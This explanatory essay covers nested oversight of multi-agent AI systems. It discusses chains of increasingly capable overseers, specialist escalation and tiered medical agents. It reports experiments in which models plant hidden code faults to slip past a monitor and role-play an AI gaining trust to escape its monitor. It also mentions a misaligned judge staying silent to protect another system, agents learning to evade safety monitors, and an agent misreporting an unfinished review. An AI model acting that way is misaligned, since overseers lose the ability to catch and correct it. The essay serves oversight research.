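# Nested oversight of multi-agent AI systems by supervisors with limited expertise

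## What nested oversight is and why expertise runs short

Nested oversight is supervision in levels, where a person or an AI system checks the work of AI agents and another person or system checks the checker. Companies and armies have long worked this way. Overseeing AI agents is harder because the people at the top often know less about a given piece of work than the agents doing it.

An *agent* here means an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and often messaging other agents. Ian Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." His definition has four parts: a goal, which may be incomplete; a memory that lasts between interactions; a set of available actions and observations; and a "policy generator", which works out what to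 do next while the agent is running. The policy generator makes supervision hard because an agent's course of action doesn't exist until somebody gives it a goal, so an engineer can't inspect it in advance the way they can inspect the rules of an ordinary program.

A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents whose actions affect one another through messages, shared resources or delegated tasks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts a shared file system as a link between agents, just like a direct message. One agent can steer another without messaging it, by leaving a file where the other will read it.

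A company might run 100 coding agents on a payments product, in ten teams of ten that each work in a different field, such as databases, encryption, the mobile app, tax rules or fraud detection. Each team has an AI *supervisor*. A supervisor is any person or AI system with both the task and the power to check, correct or stop others. One human lead, who has spent her career on databases, oversees the ten AI supervisors, so the system has three levels. A supervisor's *span* is the number of agents or supervisors it oversees directly, which here is ten at both supervising levels. *Escalation* is when a team's supervisor passes a case up to the lead because it can't settle the case or has no authority to.

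On paper the lead's job looks manageable: ten supervisors, ten reports. But she can judge the substance of only one report in ten.

### Three limits on a supervisor

Suppose the encryption team delivers a routine that uses the same number for every message it encrypts, although the number is meant to be used only once. The program runs and passes its tests, but an outsider who collects enough messages could work out what some of them contain. The lead approves the change. Why did she miss the fault?

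Perhaps she had the whole afternoon to read the routine from top to bottom, and it looked fine to her because she had never learned what that number is for. *Limited expertise* means that a supervisor lacks the knowledge to judge some of the work it oversees, even when it sees all of that work.

Or she may understand encryption but never have gotten to the routine, in which case the limit is attention. If each agent finishes six changes a day and each change takes ten minutes to read carefully, one day's output needs 100 hours of reading. Foster treats supervising many agents largely as a problem of deciding which ones deserve scrutiny, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists a manageable span among the things oversight depends on.

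Or she may have had the knowledge and the time, but nobody showed her the problem. Two agents agreed on the reused number in a working file, and she saw only a line reporting that the encryption module was complete. This limit of visibility is easy to run into when 100 agents make 4,950 possible pairs. An *unchecked interaction* is an exchange or joint effect between agents that no supervisor both sees and can judge. Better visibility alone won't remove it, because a supervisor still has to understand what she sees.

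Reid and colleagues suggest ways to address the limits on attention and visibility. They would cap each reviewer's load to address what they call oversight saturation. When the queue exceeds the cap, the company adds reviewers, pauses low-priority agents or slows the system down. They would also sort cases by risk, so that people see the irreversible and novel ones and an automatic policy handles the rest. They also describe a problem similar to the visibility limit, which they call oversight illegibility. The reasoning behind a decision is scattered across several agents' records, and no single log contains it. They propose handoffs in a fixed, readable format, a graph of how information flows between agents, and tools that search and summarise the logs.

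These measures are all sensible, but none would have caught the reused number. A second database expert would double the number of changes the pair can read, but neither of them could judge encryption. Even if a perfect log showed the lead the faulty line and which agent wrote it, she would see no reason to object.

Hiring a cryptographer would help by adding expertise rather than labor, but part of the difficulty would remain. When the cryptographer and the encryption team's AI supervisor disagree, the lead has to decide whom to believe, and she is hardly better able to judge that dispute than she was to read the code. Foster raises the general question of how less capable supervisors, human or machine, can oversee more capable systems, and in that situation there may be no suitable expert to hire.

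How much this matters depends on the work. A supervisor can catch some faults without expertise, such as an agent declaring a security review finished after 35 of 50 items. Software is also relatively easy to oversee, because programs can verify much of what agents produce and errors tend to surface quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast it with law, where verification takes a qualified practitioner. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test, and a person who doesn't know that the number must change each time won't write a test to check that it does.

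A company can try to find out whether its reviewers are limited more by attention or by knowledge. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known-bad outputs in among those that reviewers are asked to approve, then counting how many they catch. They also suggest evaluating past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, then comparing that with what reviewers catch under normal load. This comparison measures attention well, but it can't reveal a lack of knowledge unless the slower evaluation brings in somebody who has that knowledge. A reviewer without it would miss the same fault even with more time.

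The limits also make one another worse. More visibility takes up attention, since somebody has to read the new logs. A shortage of attention can also lead to a shortage of knowledge. Reid and colleagues warn that people who approve requests by reflex may, over time, lose the skills they need to judge the work. The researchers suggest reserving a share of the decisions for humans.

### Assigning work and checking it

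People build hierarchies of agents to assign work and to check it, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. A higher agent assigns work by dividing the job and handing out the pieces, and checks work by examining what the agents below have done, with the power to send it back or stop it.

A system can have either without the other. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system that uses tiers for checking. Agents review the reasoning of others on the same tier or below, and call in human clinicians when preset conditions are met. The supervising agent in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) steps into other agents' exchanges to correct an error, offer a hint or shorten an overlong web page, but it doesn't assign work.

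Other systems do both jobs but give them to different agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, described running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planners and sub-planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

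Very often, though, one agent does both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the "agent teams" in its coding tool Claude Code as an arrangement in which Claude "plans, assigns, and supervises a group of workers". This is practical because the agent that split up the job already has the context for each piece, and the finished work comes back to it anyway. A separate chain of checkers would need its own copy of all that context, which would cost more.

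The drawback is that an agent may be a worse judge of work it assigned. In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), two of the company's engineers write that Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to verify them. They base this on practical experience rather than measurement, and one pattern they recommend is having a separate agent look for faults in each worker's output. An agent that checks work it assigned to others is still judging its own division of the task. If it forgot to ask anyone to check how the encryption and mobile teams' code fit together, it is less likely to notice the gap.

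An agent placed above another does not necessarily check its work. When a member of one of Anthropic's agent teams is in planning mode, it sends its plan to the lead agent for approval, but Anthropic states that the software approves the plan on arrival, "without the lead reviewing it". The member's edits and commands still go through permission prompts, which the human user receives. The lead would therefore look like a checkpoint for plans on an organisation chart, but the user does whatever checking takes place.

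In the payments company, each AI supervisor both assigns its team's tasks and checks the results.

### In training, before the action, or after it

Checks can also happen at different times, the earliest being during training, when the developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to this kind of training on tasks where a program can verify the result. Limited knowledge is a problem here too, and may do more lasting damage, because a scorer that can't recognise a fault rewards faulty answers as readily as sound ones. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to evade safety monitors if the monitors' scores feed back into training.

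Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. Permission prompts work this way, as does a feature of Claude Code's automatic mode in which a classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery and does not count a relayed "the user approved this" as real approval.

Checking an agent's work afterwards takes less effort than watching it in real time, and it suits work that someone can undo. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers who supervise coding agents. They delegated fairly small tasks, which made real-time watching optional and later review easier. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and the study doesn't show how people manage longer and more complex tasks. However, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence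 or steps in after the change that mattered.

Late checks do have one advantage for a supervisor with limited expertise, because consequences are often easier to judge than code. The lead can recognise a data breach even if she can't assess an encryption routine, but by then the customers' data has been exposed.

### How people build layered systems now

Most organisations don't yet have a system like the payments company's. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The exception was coding tools, where one agent started several others to work on parts of a task in parallel.

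Even there, the products differ considerably in size and structure. Anthropic's agent teams are small and flat. The company advises starting with three to five members, and a member can't start its own team. Its "dynamic workflows" are much wider. Claude writes a script that launches the agents, by default up to 16 at once and at most 1,000 in a run. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the intermediate results stay inside the script and the main agent receives only the final answer. Depending on the settings, the user can approve the planned phases before the run starts. After that, the run pauses for her only when an agent needs a permission, so if she wants to sign off between stages, she has to run each stage as a separate workflow. She can open any agent's record during the run to see its instructions, recent actions and result. With several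 hundred agents running, her problem is then mostly one of attention, since she has to know which record to open.

Researchers have tried to economise on attention by automating the choice of what to examine. Lin, Chen and colleagues found that having their supervising agent examine every interaction would cost too much, so a simple filter activates it in three situations: an explicit error, repetitive behaviour, or an overlong result from a tool. On GAIA, a benchmark of general problem-solving tasks, this cut the amount of text the system processed by about 30 percent without changing the success rate of 50.91 percent. Saving was a large part of the aim, but as a safety measure the filter would have obvious gaps. It would miss the reused number, which raises no error, repeats no action and fits on one line.

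Much less is known about the people at the top. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), which presents a prototype display that lets a user follow and correct a layered team of agents, describes user oversight of multi-agent systems as underexplored. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that nobody has yet published validated measures of how well people oversee such systems, so a technical standard that requires this oversight offers no way to verify that a company complies.

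### Four views and three disputes

There are four competing views on how to arrange oversight under these conditions. One is that overseers should form a chain of increasing capability, so that each judges a system only somewhat stronger than itself. Another is that each part of the work should go to a checker competent in that part, with only the cases the checker can't settle sent upward. A third is that supervisors should concentrate on what passes between agents, because a system can fail even when every agent has done its job properly. The fourth is that agents should be limited to the number and kind of tasks that competent people can oversee.

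They disagree about who should make the final decision when a *specialist*, who is competent in one part of the work, and a *coordinator*, who is responsible for how the parts fit together, want different things. They also disagree about whether a supervisor can rely on reports from the agents and supervisors under review, and whether more layers catch more failures or are prone to *correlated failure*, in which several checkers miss the same fault for the same reason.

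## The case for a chain of increasingly capable overseers

The lead at the payments company can't judge the encryption routine, but she could judge the work of a much weaker system whose mistakes she can still recognise. She could check that system until she trusts it, then have it check a somewhat more capable one. Once that system had earned trust, it would check the next. After a few links, a trusted system would know enough about encryption to notice that the number never changes. The lead wouldn't have learned any cryptography. She would have had to be right about the first system, and each later supervisor would have had to be right about one system slightly more capable than itself.

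Every supervisor in such a chain is weaker than the system it supervises, so the case for the chain depends on keeping each gap in capability small. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start from two premises that together support this case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. The premises are that supervising a more capable system gets harder as the gap widens, and that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as long as developers add computing power and research effort gradually. If both hold, a developer can always find a system only a little weaker than the new one to supervise it. A person who supervises the newest system directly has to bridge the whole gap, which keeps growing.

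Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a weak teacher can be good enough. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker one's imperfect judgments will end up better than its teacher. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes 2023 work by Burns and colleagues in which this effect grew stronger when they applied the method recursively. If it proves reliable, people won't have to supervise superhuman systems unaided. But as Shah and colleagues point out, nobody has a good theory of when a model will generalise from weak supervision in the way its developers want.

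### From amplification to bootstrapping

The idea of a chain of overseers goes back to two 2018 proposals about training. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question that is too hard for her into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so its copies don't help and it learns only what she can answer unaided. Once it has learned that, its copies can handle the easier pieces and she can answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. As this repeats, the model improves, but the person working with its copies stays slightly more capable than the model alone.

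Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned these almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and they stated that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

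The other proposal, *recursive reward modelling*, is closer to supervision. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the user trains a first agent with her own feedback. That agent helps her evaluate a second, which helps her evaluate a third. One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and scoring whole novels would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

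A chain of overseers works only if judging a result is easier than producing it. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The user also has to divide the evaluation without leaving anything out, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If those conditions hold and errors stay small, the argument for the whole chain resembles mathematical induction: the first agent is sound, and each sound agent helps to produce another. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors stay small or one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

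In both proposals, the person takes part at every stage but does less and less of the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a person also uses a model's help to inspect that same model whenever training changes it.

Shah and colleagues include the 2018 methods in what they call *amplified oversight*, which aims for feedback as good as a person would give if she understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to verify a contract of several thousand pages, but she can quickly judge a few lines in which a second AI claims to have found a flaw. Shah and colleagues call the chain itself *bootstrapping*. When a developer trains a new system, the previous generation acts as the judge. They assume the developer has already aligned this judge, meaning that it pursues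 the goals its developer intended.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a limit to bootstrapping. It makes sense while the developer is trying to prevent misalignment, since a well-aligned judge will do its best. It is harder to apply to the defences a developer keeps in case prevention fails, because the judge may then be misaligned too and deliberately not report what it sees. They therefore recommend testing judges on artificial failures that look like real ones. A judge protecting another system would have to stay silent reliably, since flagging the behaviour even half the time would probably expose it.

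### Oversight as a game with ratings

Nobody had said much about how often such a chain would work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put a number on it. They model oversight as a game between a *Guard*, typically the weaker player, and a *Houdini*, who tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from the difference between two players' scores. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

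1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in 11 (9.1 percent).

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and a model has separate ratings for playing Guard and playing Houdini. The researchers also needed a measure of general capability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by which answers people prefer. They then asked how general capability translates into skill at the game, and proposed a line with three parts. Below some threshold, g1, a model is too weak to play properly and its task rating stays at a floor. Above a higher threshold, g2, it already plays as well as the game allows and the rating stays at a ceiling. In between, for a model with general rating g,

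task rating = floor + slope × (g − g1)

A slope of 2 means that skill at the task rises by two points for each extra point of general capability. A toddler who loses every game of chess is at the floor, and two perfect players who always draw at noughts and crosses are at the ceiling.

Engels and colleagues tested this three-part line on a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the line, with some deviations among the weaker models.

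Once Guards reach the flat part at their ceiling, replacing one with a more capable Guard doesn't improve oversight, so adding further links to the chain is useless. The flat part at the floor is a problem at the human end of the chain. Shah and colleagues cite an argument that debate between AIs helps a human judge only if she is above some minimum level of ability, and it isn't yet clear whether people are above it.

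### Which side gains from being smarter

Fourteen language models took part in the four main games, although one sat out Debate and another Wargames.

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one player who is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia removes a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote somebody out. More capable models played both roles better, but the villagers gained more from each extra point of general capability.

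In Debate, two models argue for opposing answers over three rounds, and a third, the Guard, picks the winner from the transcript. The Guard can't see the source text behind the question, which imitates a supervisor who knows less than the systems she oversees. On TruthfulQA, the question set Engels and colleagues used for their main results, more capable Guards did better, but more capable debaters did not. The pattern was similar on two other question sets. On a fourth, BoolQ, greater capability made little difference for either the Guard or the debaters.

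Backdoor Code used 225 Python programs from competition problems. Houdini plants a hidden fault in a program and wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output for an input Houdini chooses, and gets past the Guard. The Guard judges the program five times and goes with the majority. In this game, Houdini gained more from capability than the Guard did. More capable models were more likely to produce a working fault, but the Guards were no worse at catching working faults written by more capable models.

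Wargames takes place at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. One model plays the company's AI, with a prompt telling it to gain trust and try to escape, and another plays the monitor that should prevent this. Over five turns, each standing for a month, both submit five actions. A third model narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Each pairing played 50 times. More capable monitors did better, but the capability of the model playing the AI made little difference to its results.

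The Guard gained more in three of the four games. This is the study's best evidence for a chain, because each link replaces the previous Guard with a more capable one.

### How many links to use

Suppose a company has a Guard it trusts and wants to oversee a system whose general capability is 800 points higher. It could do this in one step or divide the distance into n equal steps, with each system that passes becoming the Guard for the next. Engels and colleagues require the Guard to win every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

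The calculation is simplest when both sides have a slope of 1. Let D be the general gap between the first Guard and the final system. Let T be the task gap, which is how far the final system's rating as Houdini exceeds the first Guard's rating as Guard. Then T − D is Houdini's lead when both players are equally capable in general. At each step Houdini is also D/n points more capable than its Guard, so its lead is T − D + D/n. Every step has the same odds, and the chance of winning all n is

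(1 + 10^((T − D + D/n) / 400))^(−n)

With a general gap of 800 points and a task gap of 400, Houdini would be 400 points behind at equal capability, so the game favors the Guard.

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard wins a given step | Guard wins every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | −133 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | −200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | −240 | 79.9% | 32.6% |

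Four steps are best. Smaller steps are easier to win, but the Guard has to win more of them. No step can be safer than a game between equals, which the Guard wins 10 times out of 11 here, so past a certain point adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. Ten steps succeed 23.0 percent of the time, and twenty succeed about 9 percent of the time, roughly the same as having no chain.

If both gaps are 400 instead, one step still succeeds 9.1 percent of the time, because Houdini again has a 400-point lead, but two steps succeed only 5.8 percent of the time. Neither side has an advantage at equal capability, so the Guard wins less than half of its games however small the steps are, and each extra step adds another factor of less than a half to the overall probability of success.

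Dividing the capability gap into steps can help a great deal if a supervisor would beat an equally capable system at the task of oversight. If it would not, a chain with equal slopes does worse than a single attempt. When a game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10) / 400, where D is the gap in general capability, or about one step for every 174 points. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.63, which in practice means nine steps.

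The slopes determine whether the Guard's position improves or worsens further up the chain. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guard's slope is steeper than Houdini's, Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps increases as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but once both sides are capable enough, Houdini's faster gains make a single step best again.

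### What the estimates mean

The researchers used the slopes from their games and the best number of steps for each to estimate how often a chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. These rates fall further as the gap widens.

A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right 50 percent of the time, so the chain improves on guessing by less than two percentage points, even though Debate's result looks far better than the others. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American safety targets of fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

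A chain also has to work more than once. Suppose a company runs one every month, each has a 99 percent chance of success, and a single failure means losing control for good. A formula in the same study gives the company even odds of losing control within 69 months, or just under six years. So even a 99 percent success rate, which no game came close to, might not be enough.

These numbers are bad for anyone who hoped to rely on a chain alone, but a defender could reasonably reply that they reflect the games more than chains in general. In Wargames, for example, Houdini's skill hardly changed with its general capability, so a Guard that loses badly to a Houdini 400 points ahead would lose about as badly to an equally capable one. The main problem there is that the game favors Houdini from the start, not the capability gap, and a company has some say in which game it plays. Engels and colleagues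 advise designing oversight tasks so that the Guard begins with an advantage and gains more from added capability than Houdini does. At the payments company, that might mean giving the supervisor reference implementations, the power to demand simpler code, or several hours for each routine. Their Guards were also general-purpose models working from prompts, and a system trained specifically for oversight might do better.

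*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the reliability of nested oversight, in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones, as something to quantify. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) starts from earlier research in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, work it says Engels and colleagues extended, and examines whether stronger models actively exploit their supervisors' limits. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a way to constrain an agent's actions during deployment, with formal guarantees. The last two papers address how one supervisor copes with a stronger system, so they could improve a single link, but they don't provide the missing test of a chain.

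### From separate games to a working chain

The researchers never ran a chain either. They measured single steps and multiplied the results, which is correct only if the outcome of one step doesn't affect the odds of the next. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

A related difficulty is that, in the calculation, the system that loses to the Guard in one step becomes the Guard in the next. Losing doesn't make it trustworthy, just as a Mafia player who is caught doesn't become a villager. That takes something else, such as retraining, between steps, and none of the four games measures whether it works. A Guard could spot every bad action in a test and still approve a system with a flaw that the test never revealed, and that system would then judge the next one.

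*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026) makes this worry more concrete. It reports that models trained repeatedly on their own safe outputs became less safe over successive rounds, even though the first model didn't appear unsafe. The experiments covered two model families, with at most 32 billion parameters, and involved models learning from themselves rather than a weaker supervisor checking a stronger one, so they don't show that a chain of overseers would decay in the same way. The result still weakens the argument by induction, because it shows that a process can start from a model that looks safe, use only material that looks safe, and produce a less safe model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises another problem, which is that recursive reward modelling and debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence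 that may share an error.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) raises the more sweeping objection that an adequate supervisor of a generally intelligent system must itself be generally intelligent, so whatever prevents anyone from certifying the system also prevents them from certifying its supervisor. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, and no finite number of levels removes it. This is hard to refute as an argument against certainty, but Engels and colleagues estimate a probability, and a company might accept a very small chance of failure without proof that failure is impossible. However, the chance of failure they estimate is far from small.

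Their adversaries may also have been too weak. The Houdinis were ordinary models that played a hostile part because a prompt told them to. A model that training had made hostile might behave differently, and as the researchers note, describing an escape in a role-playing game is a long way from carrying one out. They would have preferred to train their adversaries, but many of the models were proprietary and didn't allow it. This makes the estimates uncertain in both directions, though I'd expect

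 trained adversaries to lower them more often than raise them.

The models were also old, as the experiments ran from February to April 2025 and the most capable player was a version of GPT-4o. General ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pairing that played. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches its ceiling before that gap. The real figures will be lower if Guards level off first and higher if Houdinis do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that current oversight methods depend on properties of today's AI systems that are likely to erode, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to make up for the loss. A supervisor that does well against one generation of models may therefore have fewer ways to check the next.

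The person at the other end of the chain may have less reliable judgment than the scheme requires. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had people research an AI system's answers online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. The researchers tested only simple procedures and caution against drawing conclusions about scalable oversight as a whole. Shah and colleagues also report mostly negative findings from an experiment in which models debated about code before human judges with no coding experience. Those judges were in much the same position as the lead is with encryption. She can protect herself by starting the chain with a less capable system, whose answers she can compare with known ones, but the chain then needs more links to reach the same level of capability.

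Even a perfect chain would miss part of the failure at the payments company. Each step in the calculation has only one overseen player. Mafia has several Guards but one Houdini, and Engels and colleagues note that adding more Houdinis could change the results considerably. A supervisor who judges individual agents very well may never see the exchange in which two agents settled on the reused number.

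The calculation also treats general capability as a single number. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the questions of how to model "more capable" in a series of overseers and whether some interpretations would make the scheme harder or even impossible. These questions matter in practice because an AI supervisor's knowledge may be as uneven as the lead's. Two systems with similar overall ratings can differ widely in cryptography, and only that difference matters for the reused number.

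## The case for specialist checkers that pass hard cases upward

Since any supervisor's knowledge is likely to be uneven, a company could choose each checker for the field it checks instead of looking for one that is better at everything. The payments company would give the encryption team a supervisor that knows cryptography. That supervisor would notice that the number never changes and send the routine back without involving the lead.

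She would hear about the cases the supervisor couldn't settle. Suppose a partner bank accepts only an outdated encryption method. Whether to use it anyway is partly a business decision, so the supervisor passes the question up to her with an explanation of the risk. On this view, each piece of work needs one competent checker close to it, so nobody has to know everything and the people at the top spend their limited attention on exceptions.

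A narrow checker is also easier to find and test than a generally superior one. The company can test an encryption checker on a few hundred routines with known faults, and the checker doesn't need to know anything about tax. Somebody who understands cryptography has to plant the faults, but only once.

Companies worked this way long before AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

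### Why the experts end up at the top

The economist Luis Garicano explained this arrangement with a model he published in 2000. Work produces a stream of problems, some common and some rare. A worker can solve the kinds of problems she has learned to handle, but learning takes time, and the company pays for that time for each worker it trains. A worker who hasn't learned to solve a problem can ask a colleague, which takes the colleague's time even if she doesn't know the answer.

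Who should learn a topic depends on how often it comes up and how long it takes to learn compared with answering questions about it. Suppose learning a topic takes 0.2 percent of a worker's year, and answering a question takes a tenth as long as doing a task. If the topic comes up in 5 percent of tasks, each worker's questions would take 0.5 percent of a helper's year, so teaching every worker takes less time. If it comes up in 1 percent of tasks, the questions would take only 0.1 percent, so letting workers ask takes less time. The helper has to learn the topic too, but one helper can serve many workers. It therefore saves time for workers to learn the common problems and take rare ones to specialised helpers.

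The cost of asking also determines the helper's span. Let each worker take on one task per unit of time, let F be the share of tasks that workers solve themselves, and let h be the time a helper spends on each question. Each worker sends up 1 − F questions and so takes up h(1 − F) of the helper's time. A helper with n workers is fully occupied when

n × h × (1 − F) = 1

which gives a span of

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

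If h is 0.1 and workers solve 90 percent of their tasks, one helper can serve 100 of them. If the workers are slightly less able and solve only 80 percent, they ask twice as many questions, so she can serve only 50.

Each level handles only what the level below left unsolved, so it needs fewer people, which gives the company its pyramid shape. If a thousand workers have one task each and solve 90 percent of them, they send up 100 questions, enough to occupy ten helpers. If the helpers can answer 90 of those, the remaining ten occupy one expert. The rarest knowledge belongs at the top, where the company has to pay only one person to acquire it.

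By this formula, the lead at the payments company could oversee all 100 agents directly if they solved nine tasks in ten and asked her about the rest. But she is an expert in only one of the ten fields, so most of the questions would take up her time without getting a useful answer. The company therefore needs specialists between her and the agents. Garicano's model covers who solves a problem, but not who has authority when a specialist and a coordinator want different things. Oliver Hart and John Moore's model of hierarchies addresses that question.

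### What changes when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs added AI agents to a two-level version of the model. Each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems she can solve. The AI agents all have the same level of knowledge as one another. A company can run as many copies of the AI as it can rent computers for, so people's time is the scarce resource.

If the AI has about as much knowledge as the people who used to do routine work, some of those people become helpers. The most knowledgeable helpers switch to supervising AI agents, which leaves the remaining human workers with less expert help. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI took over tasks that used to involve the analysts. If the AI has as much knowledge as the people who used to help, it takes over some of the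 helping, and some of those people go back to routine work.

One person can also supervise more agents when the agents are more capable. In the researchers' worked examples, answering a question takes half as long as doing a task. One person can supervise about 3.5 AI agents that solve 42.5 percent of their problems, or about 13 that solve 85 percent.

No company in the model uses AI agents on both levels, because an AI helper has the same knowledge as an AI worker and so can't answer any question the worker couldn't. The payments company would be making this mistake if its ten supervisors were the same AI model as the agents below them. In practice, a second copy can still be useful because it can look at the work afresh or with different instructions, which the economic model leaves out. But it still wouldn't know that the number must change each time if the first copy didn't.

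In the model, nobody supervises an AI that knows more than they do. Once AI is introduced, everyone who helps others knows at least as much as the AI, and people who know less than the AI do routine work. The economics is useful for deciding how to use scarce experts, but it is of little use to a lead who knows less than her agents.

It also ranks everyone on a single scale, so that a helper knows everything her workers know and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption. In its model, each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and a person or an AI can solve it alone only with enough of both. A person may know more of one kind and the AI more of the other, so neither ranks above the other, but together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. For example, the lead and the encryption supervisor might together find a fault that depends on both how the database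 stores encryption keys and how the encryption routine uses them.

This strengthens the case for specialists, but it makes it less clear what passing a case "upward" should mean. The best person to ask may be at the same level in another team, and a fixed chain of command could send a hard question about encryption to a database expert just because she is more senior.

### Three tiers of medical agents

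*Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the healthcare system in which agents review one another's reasoning, puts this view into practice. One agent lists the kinds of expertise a case needs, such as pharmacy, cardiology or medical ethics. Another assigns each expert to one of three tiers according to the complexity and risk of the case. The first tier has at most three agents, the second two and the third one. All of them are general-purpose language models prompted to play a medical role.

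The first tier quickly screens the case for obvious dangers. Agents on the second tier review it in depth, each within its own specialty, and can challenge the first tier's conclusions. The third tier handles whatever is still ambiguous or critical. Every agent reports a risk level, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and whether the case should go to a higher tier.

One agent's request is enough to trigger an escalation, even if others on its tier disagree. The tier above can accept the case or send it back with feedback. The second tier accepted 85.0 percent of requests from the first, and the third accepted 70.1 percent of requests from the second. The system calls in a human clinician mostly for cases that the agents consider high or critical risk.

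In one example, a doctor had prescribed the wrong medication to a 21-year-old patient with kidney failure and a pacemaker, and asked for a 50-word text message apologising to the patient. A pharmacist agent on the first tier rated the risk as high and passed the case up, and the second tier did the same. The final assessment was that the risk was critical and the error needed immediate investigation. A system that only wrote the apology, as asked, could have missed the danger.

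A final decision agent reviews the opinions on every case, including those that never left the first tier, so the design isn't pure management by exception. This review gives the system a chance to correct bad judgments made lower down, but the top of the hierarchy has to deal with routine cases too. The system chooses all its experts at the start and can't recruit more later. If it mistakes a hard case for a simple one and recruits nobody above the first tier, no higher-tier expert is available when an agent asks for help.

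*Tiered Agentic Oversight* compares the system with ten alternatives, including single models, majority votes and debates between models. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | What it measures | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Handling of unethical medical requests, scored 1 to 5 | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to difficult clinical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
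| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that follow a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to text and images meant to elicit unsafe advice | 90.3% | 89.2% |

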